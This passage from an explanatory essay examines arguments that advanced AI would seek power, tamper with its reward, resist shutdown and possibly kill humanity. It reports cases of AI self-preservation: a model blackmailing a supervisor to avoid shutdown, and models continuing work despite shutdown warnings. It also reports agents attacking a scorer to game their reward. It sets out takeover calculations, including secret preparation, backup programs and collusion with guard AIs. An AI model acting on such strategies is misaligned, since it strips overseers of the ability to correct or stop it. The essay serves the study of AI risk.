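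Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size. The weakest step in his argument seems to be the one from the designers' goals to the AI's own. People often know what their grandparents hoped they would do with their lives, but feel free to do something else. An AI could also settle the hard cases by choosing whichever sort of clip is cheapest to make, and the result would be just as coherent. Petersen notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to a related view on the grounds that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim at as much suffering as possible.

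### What most goals have in common

Suppose a powerful AI could have almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) credits Stephen Omohundro with the argument that most of those goals would make it dangerous. Omohundro warned in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. Without them, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He listed six tendencies that he expected in any advanced AI, and Bostrom listed five in 2012.

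| Omohundro (2008) | Bostrom (2012) |
|---|---|
| Protecting itself | Self-preservation |
| Preserving its utility function | Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) |
| Improving itself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition |
| Being rational | |
| Preventing counterfeit utility (faking its own measure of success) | |
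| | Technological perfection |

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the standard illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Omohundro called the tendencies to pursue such goals "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because the AI need not feel any urge to pursue them. Most people fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

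An agent can have good reasons to change its own goals. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that misses out on deals because potential partners don't trust it. It might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them inspect its code to check. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing in this way. An obvious reply is that the agent often has to decide about the change beforehand, while it still has the old goal and can see how the change would hinder it. And even if rationality permits an agent to drop its goals, that is no particular reason to expect it to.

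Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any rise in the probability of success is enough, a coffee-fetching robot could promote its goal by carrying a spare battery, moving to a town with fewer power cuts, or conquering a country. But the robot might not take an action just because it would help a little.

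### Counting reward functions

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of the second premise in the paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The basic idea works in a very small example.

An agent has to choose one of four end states, where it will then stay for ever. Three of them are rooms, A, B and C, and the fourth is shutdown. We give each state a reward by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, independently and from the same distribution each time, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Ties have probability zero, and no state has any advantage over the others, so each is the best with probability 1/4:

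P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

P(the agent avoids shutdown) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Three quarters of the reward functions drawn in this way therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms and one shutdown state, the figure would be 99 percent. Few reward functions favour shutdown because it is only one option among many, and the calculation does not assume that it is unpleasant.

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 for the three rooms, and therefore shuts itself down. If we swap the 10 with the reward for any one room, the agent prefers that room, so one reward function that favours shutdown gives us three that don't. Thorstad (2026) explains the general result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another,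 and the agent can reach each region by only one action. Then at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

The theorems also rely on a definition of power, which is roughly how well the agent can expect to do from a state when we don't know what it will want:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and reward one step later counts for γ times as much. E means the average over the reward functions we think possible. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

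Suppose the agent is in a corridor and can step into room A, B or C and stay there. The formula then gives the average of the largest of three random numbers between 0 and 1, which is 3/4. For an agent that has already shut down, it gives the average of one such number, which is 1/2. The agent in the corridor has more power in this sense because it can still choose a room.

Based on results like these, Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Even their proofs establish less about trained systems than they may seem to.

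Training does not pick an AI's goals at random. Thorstad asks us to imagine that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but has almost no effect on what he is likely to do. His upbringing shaped his values, and developers likewise shape an AI's goals, though with less certain results.

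The count also depends on how we divide up the world. Thorstad suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If our small example had 97 sheep-counting states and the same three rooms, the agent would end up counting sheep for ever under 97 percent of reward functions. Anyone who accepts this result must also accept that there is an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that the sheep states are so alike that a sensible agent would treat them as one, but that argument no longer relies on the count, so it needs another reason to think that agents will avoid shutdown.

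The theorems describe an agent that gets the highest possible reward. The robot vacuum's reward adjusted two stored numbers, but the robot did not come to want the reward. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address this in 2023 by considering goals that an agent might learn. They assumed that training settles how the agent behaves in situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, the agent would choose a different option under most of those goals.

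In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the assumption of equal likelihood ignores the purpose of learning, which is to apply lessons to new cases. Someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft from other cases. Language models can also apply what they have learned to cases they haven't seen. The CoinRun agent doesn't fully support either side. When the coin moved, the agent didn't pick a destination at random, as the assumption would suggest, but it hadn't learned the intended goal either.

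### Biases and incentives

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the second premise without relying on training. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices decision theory would then favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. The bias towards keeping one's desires agrees with Bostrom's prediction. But a bias only makes a choice more likely, and how much more likely depends on how we distribute probability over possible desires.

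Clark reports that Gallow, by contrast, concludes that we should not give "better than even odds" to an agent making choices that promote its survival. The small example gave odds of three to one only because it had three rooms and one shutdown state, and with one room the odds would have been even.

Clark thinks this doesn't remove the main worry. An agent with a fixed goal that takes time will still achieve less if someone shuts it down early, and we don't have to average over random desires to see that. Any chance that humans will stop the agent therefore lowers what it can expect to achieve, and it would gain from reducing that chance if it could do so without giving up much.

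Clark grants that this shows an incentive and doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent might lose more than it gains by resisting, or it might have no way to resist. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure what its goal should be, or that thinks its overseers might catch its mistakes, because that agent has a reason to let people interrupt it.

Clark also makes the more unusual claim that even a well-intentioned AI would have an incentive to seek power. An AI with a settled goal of human welfare would have no reason to kill humanity, but it might still achieve more by controlling the few people able to overrule it. If a thousand people held that authority and the AI counted the welfare of eight billion people equally, making those thousand lives worthless would lose only one part in eight million of the total. A slightly better plan for everyone else would more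 than make up for that loss. The example assumes that the AI simply adds up welfare and sees no value in oversight, and a developer could try to avoid both. Still, it shows how an AI could seek power over people while caring about them, so indifferent AIs may not be the only dangerous ones.

### From useful power to taking over

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for disaster needs, is that they would pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he wants to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other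 people's welfare.

Some arithmetic makes clear what has to be true for an AI to behave differently. Say that an AI can expect C units of whatever it wants by cooperating with people. If it tries to take power, it succeeds with probability p and gets T units, and if it fails it gets nothing. Let h be the weight, in the same units, that it gives to the harm a successful takeover would do to people. It prefers to try when

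p × (T − h) > C

For a paperclip maximiser, h is zero and T might be a million times C, so it should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is better than one in a million. If an AI only has to fetch one cup of coffee and is 99 percent certain to get it by cooperating, taking over the world can raise that chance by at most one percentage point, so it should try only if p is above 0.99. An agent whose h is larger than its T would never try, even if it were certain to win.

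The third premise is more plausible for goals that have no natural stopping point than for modest ones. But the premise is also about an agent *far* more capable than humans, for which p might be very close to 1. An AI with a 99.9 percent chance of taking over would have some reason to do so even to get the coffee, provided that h was zero and the takeover took no extra time or effort. Once success is nearly certain, a modest goal gives little protection, and most of the remaining protection comes from the AI's concern for people.

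Thorstad describes two ways that concern could fail. An AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, which makes h too small. Or it might value some other goal so highly that even a fair amount of concern makes no difference, which makes T too large. He accepts that training will produce flawed goals. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned by most definitions, though nobody would worry about it. But he doubts that the flaws will be nearly as large as the argument needs.

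The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials on them. As a test, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider doing this. It answered no, explaining that the aim was to save lives and end suffering. He argues that language models don't take instructions in the stupidly literal way that the old stories require.

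A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task to finish and the means to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often understood that the attack was not allowed. They sought information about their scorer as an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense. This was a small case of the conflict that the third premise predicts, though it fell far short of disempowering humanity.

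### Models that keep working after a shutdown warning

If an AI does seek power, the obvious remedy is to turn it off. Several research groups have therefore tested whether current models would allow this. In an experiment made public when Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave the model access to invented emails. It could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

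Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test, which Thorstad's shutdown paper examines closely. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

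Clearer instructions helped some models more than others. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the prompt also told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

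Researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next task. They also stopped resisting when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them out and replace them with something more capable. An agent trying to survive should have resisted harder after hearing this. The result suggests that the models in the maths test were mostly trying to finish a job under confusing instructions.

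Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too, but he doesn't accept that these experiments are much evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe. In the maths test, carrying on harmed nobody, and the cases of resistance came mostly from one model out of thirteen. It was also one study of a single task. These are good reasons for caution about the maths test, but they don't account for the blackmail, where the model had to form a plan against a particular person. The models in both experiments also date from 2025. The Hugging Face attack involved later agents, but it didn't test whether they would let someone stop them.

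A 2024 proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with off switches. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own off button will leave it alone only if it doesn't care whether anyone presses it. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected 7 points, but cutting the chance of a press to 10 percent gives it 9.4, so it interferes if it can. If the two values were swapped, it would try to press the button itself.

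Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change those numbers. His dog would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but drops it when he tells it to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running but also prefer to stop when someone asks. An urgent request is also evidence that the AI may be about to cause a disaster, so the 10 points for carrying on might really be −1,000. This is convincing for an AI that would count the disaster as a loss, but one that didn't mind the disaster would learn from the request only that people were coming to stop it.

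Designers could instead try to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this by training agents in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They rewarded the agents for making each possible game length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

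Thorstad objects that indifference makes an agent perform worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100 coins. An agent indifferent between the two games extends it half the time and averages 50.5. He calls the difference a safety tax, and thinks we should find out how serious the shutdown problem is before accepting it. Giving up about half the coins seems reasonable if the danger is extinction, but a company whose competitors don't accept the same loss may disagree.

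### Weak goals and mixed goals

The calculation that favours takeover also depends on the AI noticing its opportunities and acting on them. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, points out that a system can be goal-directed enough to be useful without taking every opportunity to advance its goal. An AI that books holidays might compare a hundred flights and telephone a hotel without buying the airline to guarantee a seat, or even thinking of doing so. Most people pursue most of their goals this way. If useful AIs continue to do the same, we can learn little about them from a result about perfect maximisers.

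Commercial demand for AIs that can complete long projects is a reason to expect more goal-directed systems, but it doesn't show how goal-directed they will become. A company gains from an AI that works on a problem all weekend but not from one that takes over the company, so it will try to stop well short of that. Its success depends on whether AIs can be trained to be both persistent and restrained, and the Hugging Face agents were much more persistent than restrained.

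Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a single-minded superintelligence is close to impossible. Animals evolved many ways of judging a situation, including hunger, fear, disgust and curiosity, rather than one number to maximise. These often conflict and hold each other in check, as when a hungry animal stops eating because it hears a twig crack. Heylighen thinks that language models have picked up a similar mixture from human writing. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible looks for plausible next steps, and Heylighen puts the probability that it will propose using human flesh at zero.

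He adds that a true maximiser would never finish thinking. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An intelligent agent has to ignore almost all of them, and Heylighen thinks it needs a rich set of values to decide what to ignore. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds as well as humans.

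The calculation rules out a perfect maximiser, but an imperfect one could still be dangerous. Chess programs pursue a single goal and beat every human player without examining 10<sup>88</sup> games. A paperclip maximiser in Yudkowsky's sense could use rules of thumb, overlook the nesting birds, and still notice that people could switch it off.

Heylighen's account of language models is more persuasive because it describes systems that exist. He says they have no goals except those their users supply, and are unlikely to produce criminal plans because public writing mostly condemns crime. But nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Further training after a model first learns from text can make it better at getting results, but can also make it more likely to produce plans that were unlikely before. Heylighen accepts that a model might take an unethical step, such as blackmail,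 to help a user, and he trusts developers to train this out.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a simpler answer to the argument from many values. A mixture of goals is no safer than a single goal if it doesn't include concern for people. An AI might want paperclips, mathematical proofs and many kinds of beautiful crystals, and get bored if it has too much of any one of them. Its goals would hold each other in check, as Heylighen describes, so it would not pursue any of them fanatically. It might hesitate for a long time over whether to turn a wheat field into a factory, a computing centre or a crystal garden, but the farmer would lose the field in any of these cases.

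Heylighen's argument is reassuring, then, only if the mixture that a model learns from human writing includes concern for people, and that concern is strong enough to outweigh the rest when they conflict. Human writing contains a great deal of such concern, but the scruples of the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely stopped them.

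## Whether a reward-seeking AI would seize control of its reward

An AI that learned a mixture of goals from human writing might care about people, but some researchers worry that RL will instead produce a capable agent that wants little besides its reward. Its designers would intend the reward to track some useful task, but the agent could get more reward by taking over the machinery that delivers it. It would then have a reason to keep people away from that machinery permanently.

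Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between interfering with the reward function itself and feeding it false information. A robot vacuum would do the first by rewriting its dust-counting program, and the second by dropping a stone into its bin to fool the scales. If it tipped out its bin and sucked up the same dust again, that would be ordinary specification gaming rather than tampering, because its count of the dust going in would be accurate.

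An agent can sometimes tamper with its reward without access to the hardware. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score using only the game's controls.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that has to learn its goal from reward can never rule out that the goal is the reward itself. In an article for The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, a perfect measure of how good the world is. This sets aside the problem of choosing the wrong measure. The designers point a camera at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real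 world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number that reaches the camera. So far the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 at the time, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so it drops the box hypothesis and from then on tries to control what the camera sees.

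The designers might try to teach the agent that such rewards don't count by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "ignore this one". In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen pointed out that this training would fit equally well with the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He acknowledged that enough tricks of this kind might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent would dismiss it, and said he would like people to look into that.

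The argument relies on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in an essay called *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will look for information that is worth more than it costs.
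3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an agent with a wide range of actions couldn't achieve something, it probably could. Here, that means securing permanent control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

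The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the test, and the last two imply that it would then gain power over people, who would want to stop it.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it earns 0.8 a step from honest work, could earn 1 a step if it controlled the camera, and would lose one step's reward by testing. Let q be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, and N the number of later steps it cares about. Testing pays when

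q × 0.2 × N > 0.8, that is, when q > 4/N

If the agent cares about only five later steps, it should test only if it is already more than 80 percent sure of the camera hypothesis. If it cares about a million, one chance in 250,000 is enough. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that controlling the camera would be easy after the test.)

Cohen accepts that the third assumption would fail for an agent that has only seen chess boards. To that agent, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. But he expects most profitable agents to work in the real world, where they would need to understand cameras and computers anyway. The camera hypothesis would add very little to what they already had to know.

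An agent might fight people over a camera because an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human could damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to make this less likely. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that could raise its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent. People would think this a poor use of a planet's resources, but an agent that simply maximises expected reward would do it, because using the energy doesn't reduce its reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the paper as concluding that this competition would leave us with none.

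### When tampering pays more than work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that if an agent can tamper with its reward and then protect itself, doing so is the best possible strategy for maximising reward. No legitimate work can yield more than a permanent stream of the highest reward available. But an agent that might fail also has to decide whether the attempt is worth the risk.

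Suppose an agent earns 0.8 a step for honest work. If it tries to take over, it succeeds with probability p and gets 1 a step for ever, and if it fails it gets nothing ever again. With a discount factor of γ, a reward of r on every step is worth r / (1 − γ) in total. An immediate attempt pays when

p / (1 − γ) > 0.8 / (1 − γ), that is, when p > 0.8

Now suppose the agent needs k steps to prepare and earns nothing during that time. The attempt pays when

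γ<sup>k</sup> × p > 0.8

With p = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the left-hand side is 0.801 for 17 steps of preparation and 0.793 for 18. The agent should therefore try only if it can be ready within 17 steps. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.999, would prepare for up to 171 steps.

This agent is much more cautious than a paperclip maximiser, which might gamble on a one-in-a-million chance. Its reward can't go above 1, so even complete success would give it only a quarter more than honest work does. If the designers raised the reward for honest work to 0.99, an immediate attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99 percent.

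The example leaves out some things that favour a takeover. An honest agent can also lose its reward, because people may switch it off or replace it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of this at every step. Even with the full reward of 1 per step, honest work would then be worth about 50 in total, whereas a takeover that succeeded at once and removed the danger would be worth 100. The agent should therefore attempt a takeover if p is above roughly 0.5, so even the maximum reward would not be enough to keep it honest.

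The agent might also prepare in secret while doing its job. It would then lose no reward by waiting, so the limit of 17 steps would no longer apply. Cohen expects a capable agent to hide its plan until people can no longer stop it. For example, it might start a second program elsewhere to secure the reward, so that unplugging the original agent would not stop the plan.

Other omitted factors favour honest work. The agent may not know p, and it can't practise taking over the world. It may care about people as well as reward. It may be satisfied with a smaller kind of tampering, such as changing one number in its own memory. Cohen replies that people would notice the tampering and shut the agent down, so an agent that wanted reward for ever would also have to stop them. But an agent that cared only about the next few minutes might change the number and leave everyone alone.

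Developers could use other AIs to guard the first one. Cohen doubts this would work if the guards also wanted reward, because the first agent could offer to secure their reward along with its own. A defence against comets, for example, would protect all the agents, and none would gain much by insisting that the deal include humans. Guards that cared about something else might refuse, but to build them, developers would already need a way to give an advanced AI a goal they trusted.

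### Whether training produces agents that want reward

The robot vacuum's reward shaped its behaviour without becoming something it wanted. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power, thinks this will usually be true of advanced agents too. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect RL to produce many of these.

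He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes inside the robot that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot was presumably thinking about rubbish, so the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about the button. Later the robot becomes clever enough to see that it could press the button itself, and that doing so would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up. By then it wants rubbish in bins, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

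Turner argues that training selects for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for agents that seek reward itself. He is answering the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually find the ones that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that is the only red object around, then agents that seek red objects score the same as agents that seek reward, and training selects for both equally. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position when the coin was always at the end of the level.

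Some theorems show that certain RL methods eventually find the behaviour that gets the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply here. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. The theorems hold only under conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every possible action, and an AI that did that in the real world would soon destroy itself.

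Cohen's main reply is about an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts to find out what earns points, then deliberately pursue those points. Cohen argues that an agent good at a wide range of tasks must be able to do this, and that after finding the strategy useful in games, it would consider using it elsewhere and discover that it works there too.

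Turner's side also points out that people learn partly through reward signals in the brain, yet most of us don't devote our lives to triggering those signals. Cohen thinks this is because evolution also gave us some goals directly. For example, many people can remember being attracted to someone before they had any experience that could have rewarded the attraction. He rejects the comparison with humans because an agent that got all its goals from RL would have no innate goals to compete with reward.

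The video games show that a capable agent must be able to work out what earns a score, but not that it must want the score for its own sake. A professional game tester, for example, can work out what earns points without caring about the points themselves. Cohen's argument is more convincing for an agent that is still unsure what its goal is and treats its reward as evidence of it. An agent that had already settled on wanting rubbish in bins, and used a camera to check, would gain nothing by fooling the camera.

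Whether an AI would pursue reward also depends on the type of RL. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that led to reward more likely. A model-based agent instead learns to predict what will happen, including how much reward it will get, and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent pursues reward, or at least predicted reward, by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent built to maximise reward, would kill people and secure its reward, but he doesn't think we can learn much from AIXI about the systems people actually train.

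Even if Turner is right, the AI would probably still want control of the button, according to a remark in his essay by Quintin Pope, a researcher who worked with him on these ideas. People could use the button to change what the AI wants, and the AI might not want to be changed. This is the usual instrumental reason for seeking power, and it applies even to a robot that only cares about rubbish. Turner's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI would spend its future collecting reward than to doubt that it would resist its trainers.

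### Learning from reward without seizing it

The easiest of the argument's assumptions to design around is that an agent would give up little reward by experimenting. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would give up a large share of them, so it probably wouldn't experiment. But it also couldn't plan the long projects that many developers want agents for.

Cohen's essay also considers an agent that learns from reward for a while and then knows it will never see any more, so it can't test whether the box or the camera matters. If it gives real weight to both, it should put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also make the number on the box as high as it can. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, so neither aim would override the other. In the example, a high number on the box means a good world, but the agent could not keep refining its idea of what people want.

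Everitt and colleagues study agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite the function, because the rewritten version plays no part in its choice. The agent may still have a reason to fool the sensors that supply the function with information. Everitt and colleagues propose another change to prevent this. Cohen objects that the change works only if the designers can give the agent an accurate model of its environment, and nobody has one for the real world.

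*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes a more ambitious proposal. Its agent treats reward as evidence about its true goal and doesn't try to maximise the reward itself. For each state of the world, it predicts the reward it would observe there and, separately, the reward the state deserves given the agent's beliefs about what the true goal might be. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions would agree in every state that could result.

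Suppose a chess-playing agent could rewire its sensor to report a win every time. It is certain that it would then observe a reward of 1, but it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the position on the board really counts as a win. Because these predictions disagree, the rule forbids the rewiring. The rule would also forbid the test with the piece of paper, provided the agent was unsure whether the true goal concerned the box or the camera.

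Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the agent's value for an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

Here s is a state that might result, u is a goal that might be the true one, and u(s) is how good s is according to u. The sum runs over all possible states and goals. The observed reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and gets one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the agent's starting beliefs reliably. That choice matters because if the agent started out certain that a win is whatever the sensor reports, its two predictions would agree after the rewiring, and the rule would allow the rewiring. This is close to Cohen's third assumption, about whether the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously. Still, the proof shows that an agent can learn from reward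 without any incentive to seize it, so the danger doesn't follow from the use of reward alone.

### Whether the argument covers language models

While a language model is only learning to predict human writing, it is an imitation learner, a system trained to do what a human would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they had it, so an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. This argument does not cover RL agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible, whether or not they resemble a person. Cohen and Hutter also reject six opposing arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over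 the whole system's behaviour to pursue its own ends.

A commenter on the paper agrees that imitation is probably safe but finds this reasoning weak. The commenter argues that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from history who would do it if they could. The commenter thinks imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't have godlike powers. Another commenter replies that a typical person given $10 million would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion.

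Bengio and colleagues are less confident that imitators would stay within human limits. Many copies of one could run in parallel and exchange information far faster than people can, which could make even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation dangerous. Cohen is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible if imitation makes extinction unlikely but not impossible. The objections are also stronger against the claim that an imitator wouldn't take power than against the claim that it wouldn't kill everyone, because many people have wanted to rule the world but hardly any of them wanted everyone else dead.

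Steven Byrnes also excludes current language models from his warnings about RL, because he thinks they choose what to do mostly by imitating human text and less through RL. He is worried about systems that choose their actions mainly through RL and planning, which many researchers and companies are trying to build. If he is right, we can infer little about those systems from the good behavior of today's chatbots.

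RL has since become a larger part of language model training. Early chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers. During 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used RL on tasks that a program can mark, such as solving mathematics problems and writing software. Some of these tasks require many steps. The more a model's behaviour comes from this training, the less reassuring it is that the model began as an imitator.

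Cohen thinks a pure imitator has no incentive to gain power, and that adding RL gives it one. Developers can limit the effect by penalising the model for straying too far from what the imitator would do. Cohen notes that OpenAI used such a penalty in its main paper on learning from human feedback, but set its strength according to how well the model performed. He predicted that developers would rely on such penalties less as RL improved.

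A penalty may also have little effect in unfamiliar situations. If the imitator can't predict what a person would do, it will rate a wide range of actions as plausible. RL can then select whichever of them earns the most reward, even one that no person would choose.

But a language model trained with more RL is still not the agent in Cohen's argument, because RL on a task usually counts only the reward for that task. A model that came to want reward might therefore want only the reward for its current task. It would have a motive to cheat, and perhaps to break into a computer, but not to secure its reward long after the task ended. This protection would be weaker if tasks were longer, or if the model generalised from wanting the reward for one task to wanting as much reward as possible.

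The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to taking the first step in Cohen's argument when they sought information about their scorer. But those that risked their own tasks for the group don't seem to have wanted only their own reward. Someone who agrees with Turner could say that training strengthened a habit of finding out how tests work, and that the agents never wanted the reward itself. Further attacks on scorers would be unsurprising on either account. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake, and cared about the distant future, would also have a reason to keep control of the scorer after the exercise ended.

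## Whether an AI that took power would kill everyone

An agent that gained permanent control of its reward would have taken power from people, but it could still leave most of them alive. So could an agent that took power for other goals. An AI that already controlled the world might gain very little by killing everyone.

### Reasons for killing

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would kill everyone if it was completely indifferent to people and could use more resources. Burning plants, animals and human bodies for energy would let the AI do whatever else it was doing a little faster. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked for years, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth's surface yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A faster start would matter to an AI with plans in space, because distant galaxies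 are moving out of reach.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the living world as well as the asteroids, as long as each gave more energy than it took to harvest. So the AI would have no reason to leave the Earth alone just because there is far more energy elsewhere. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

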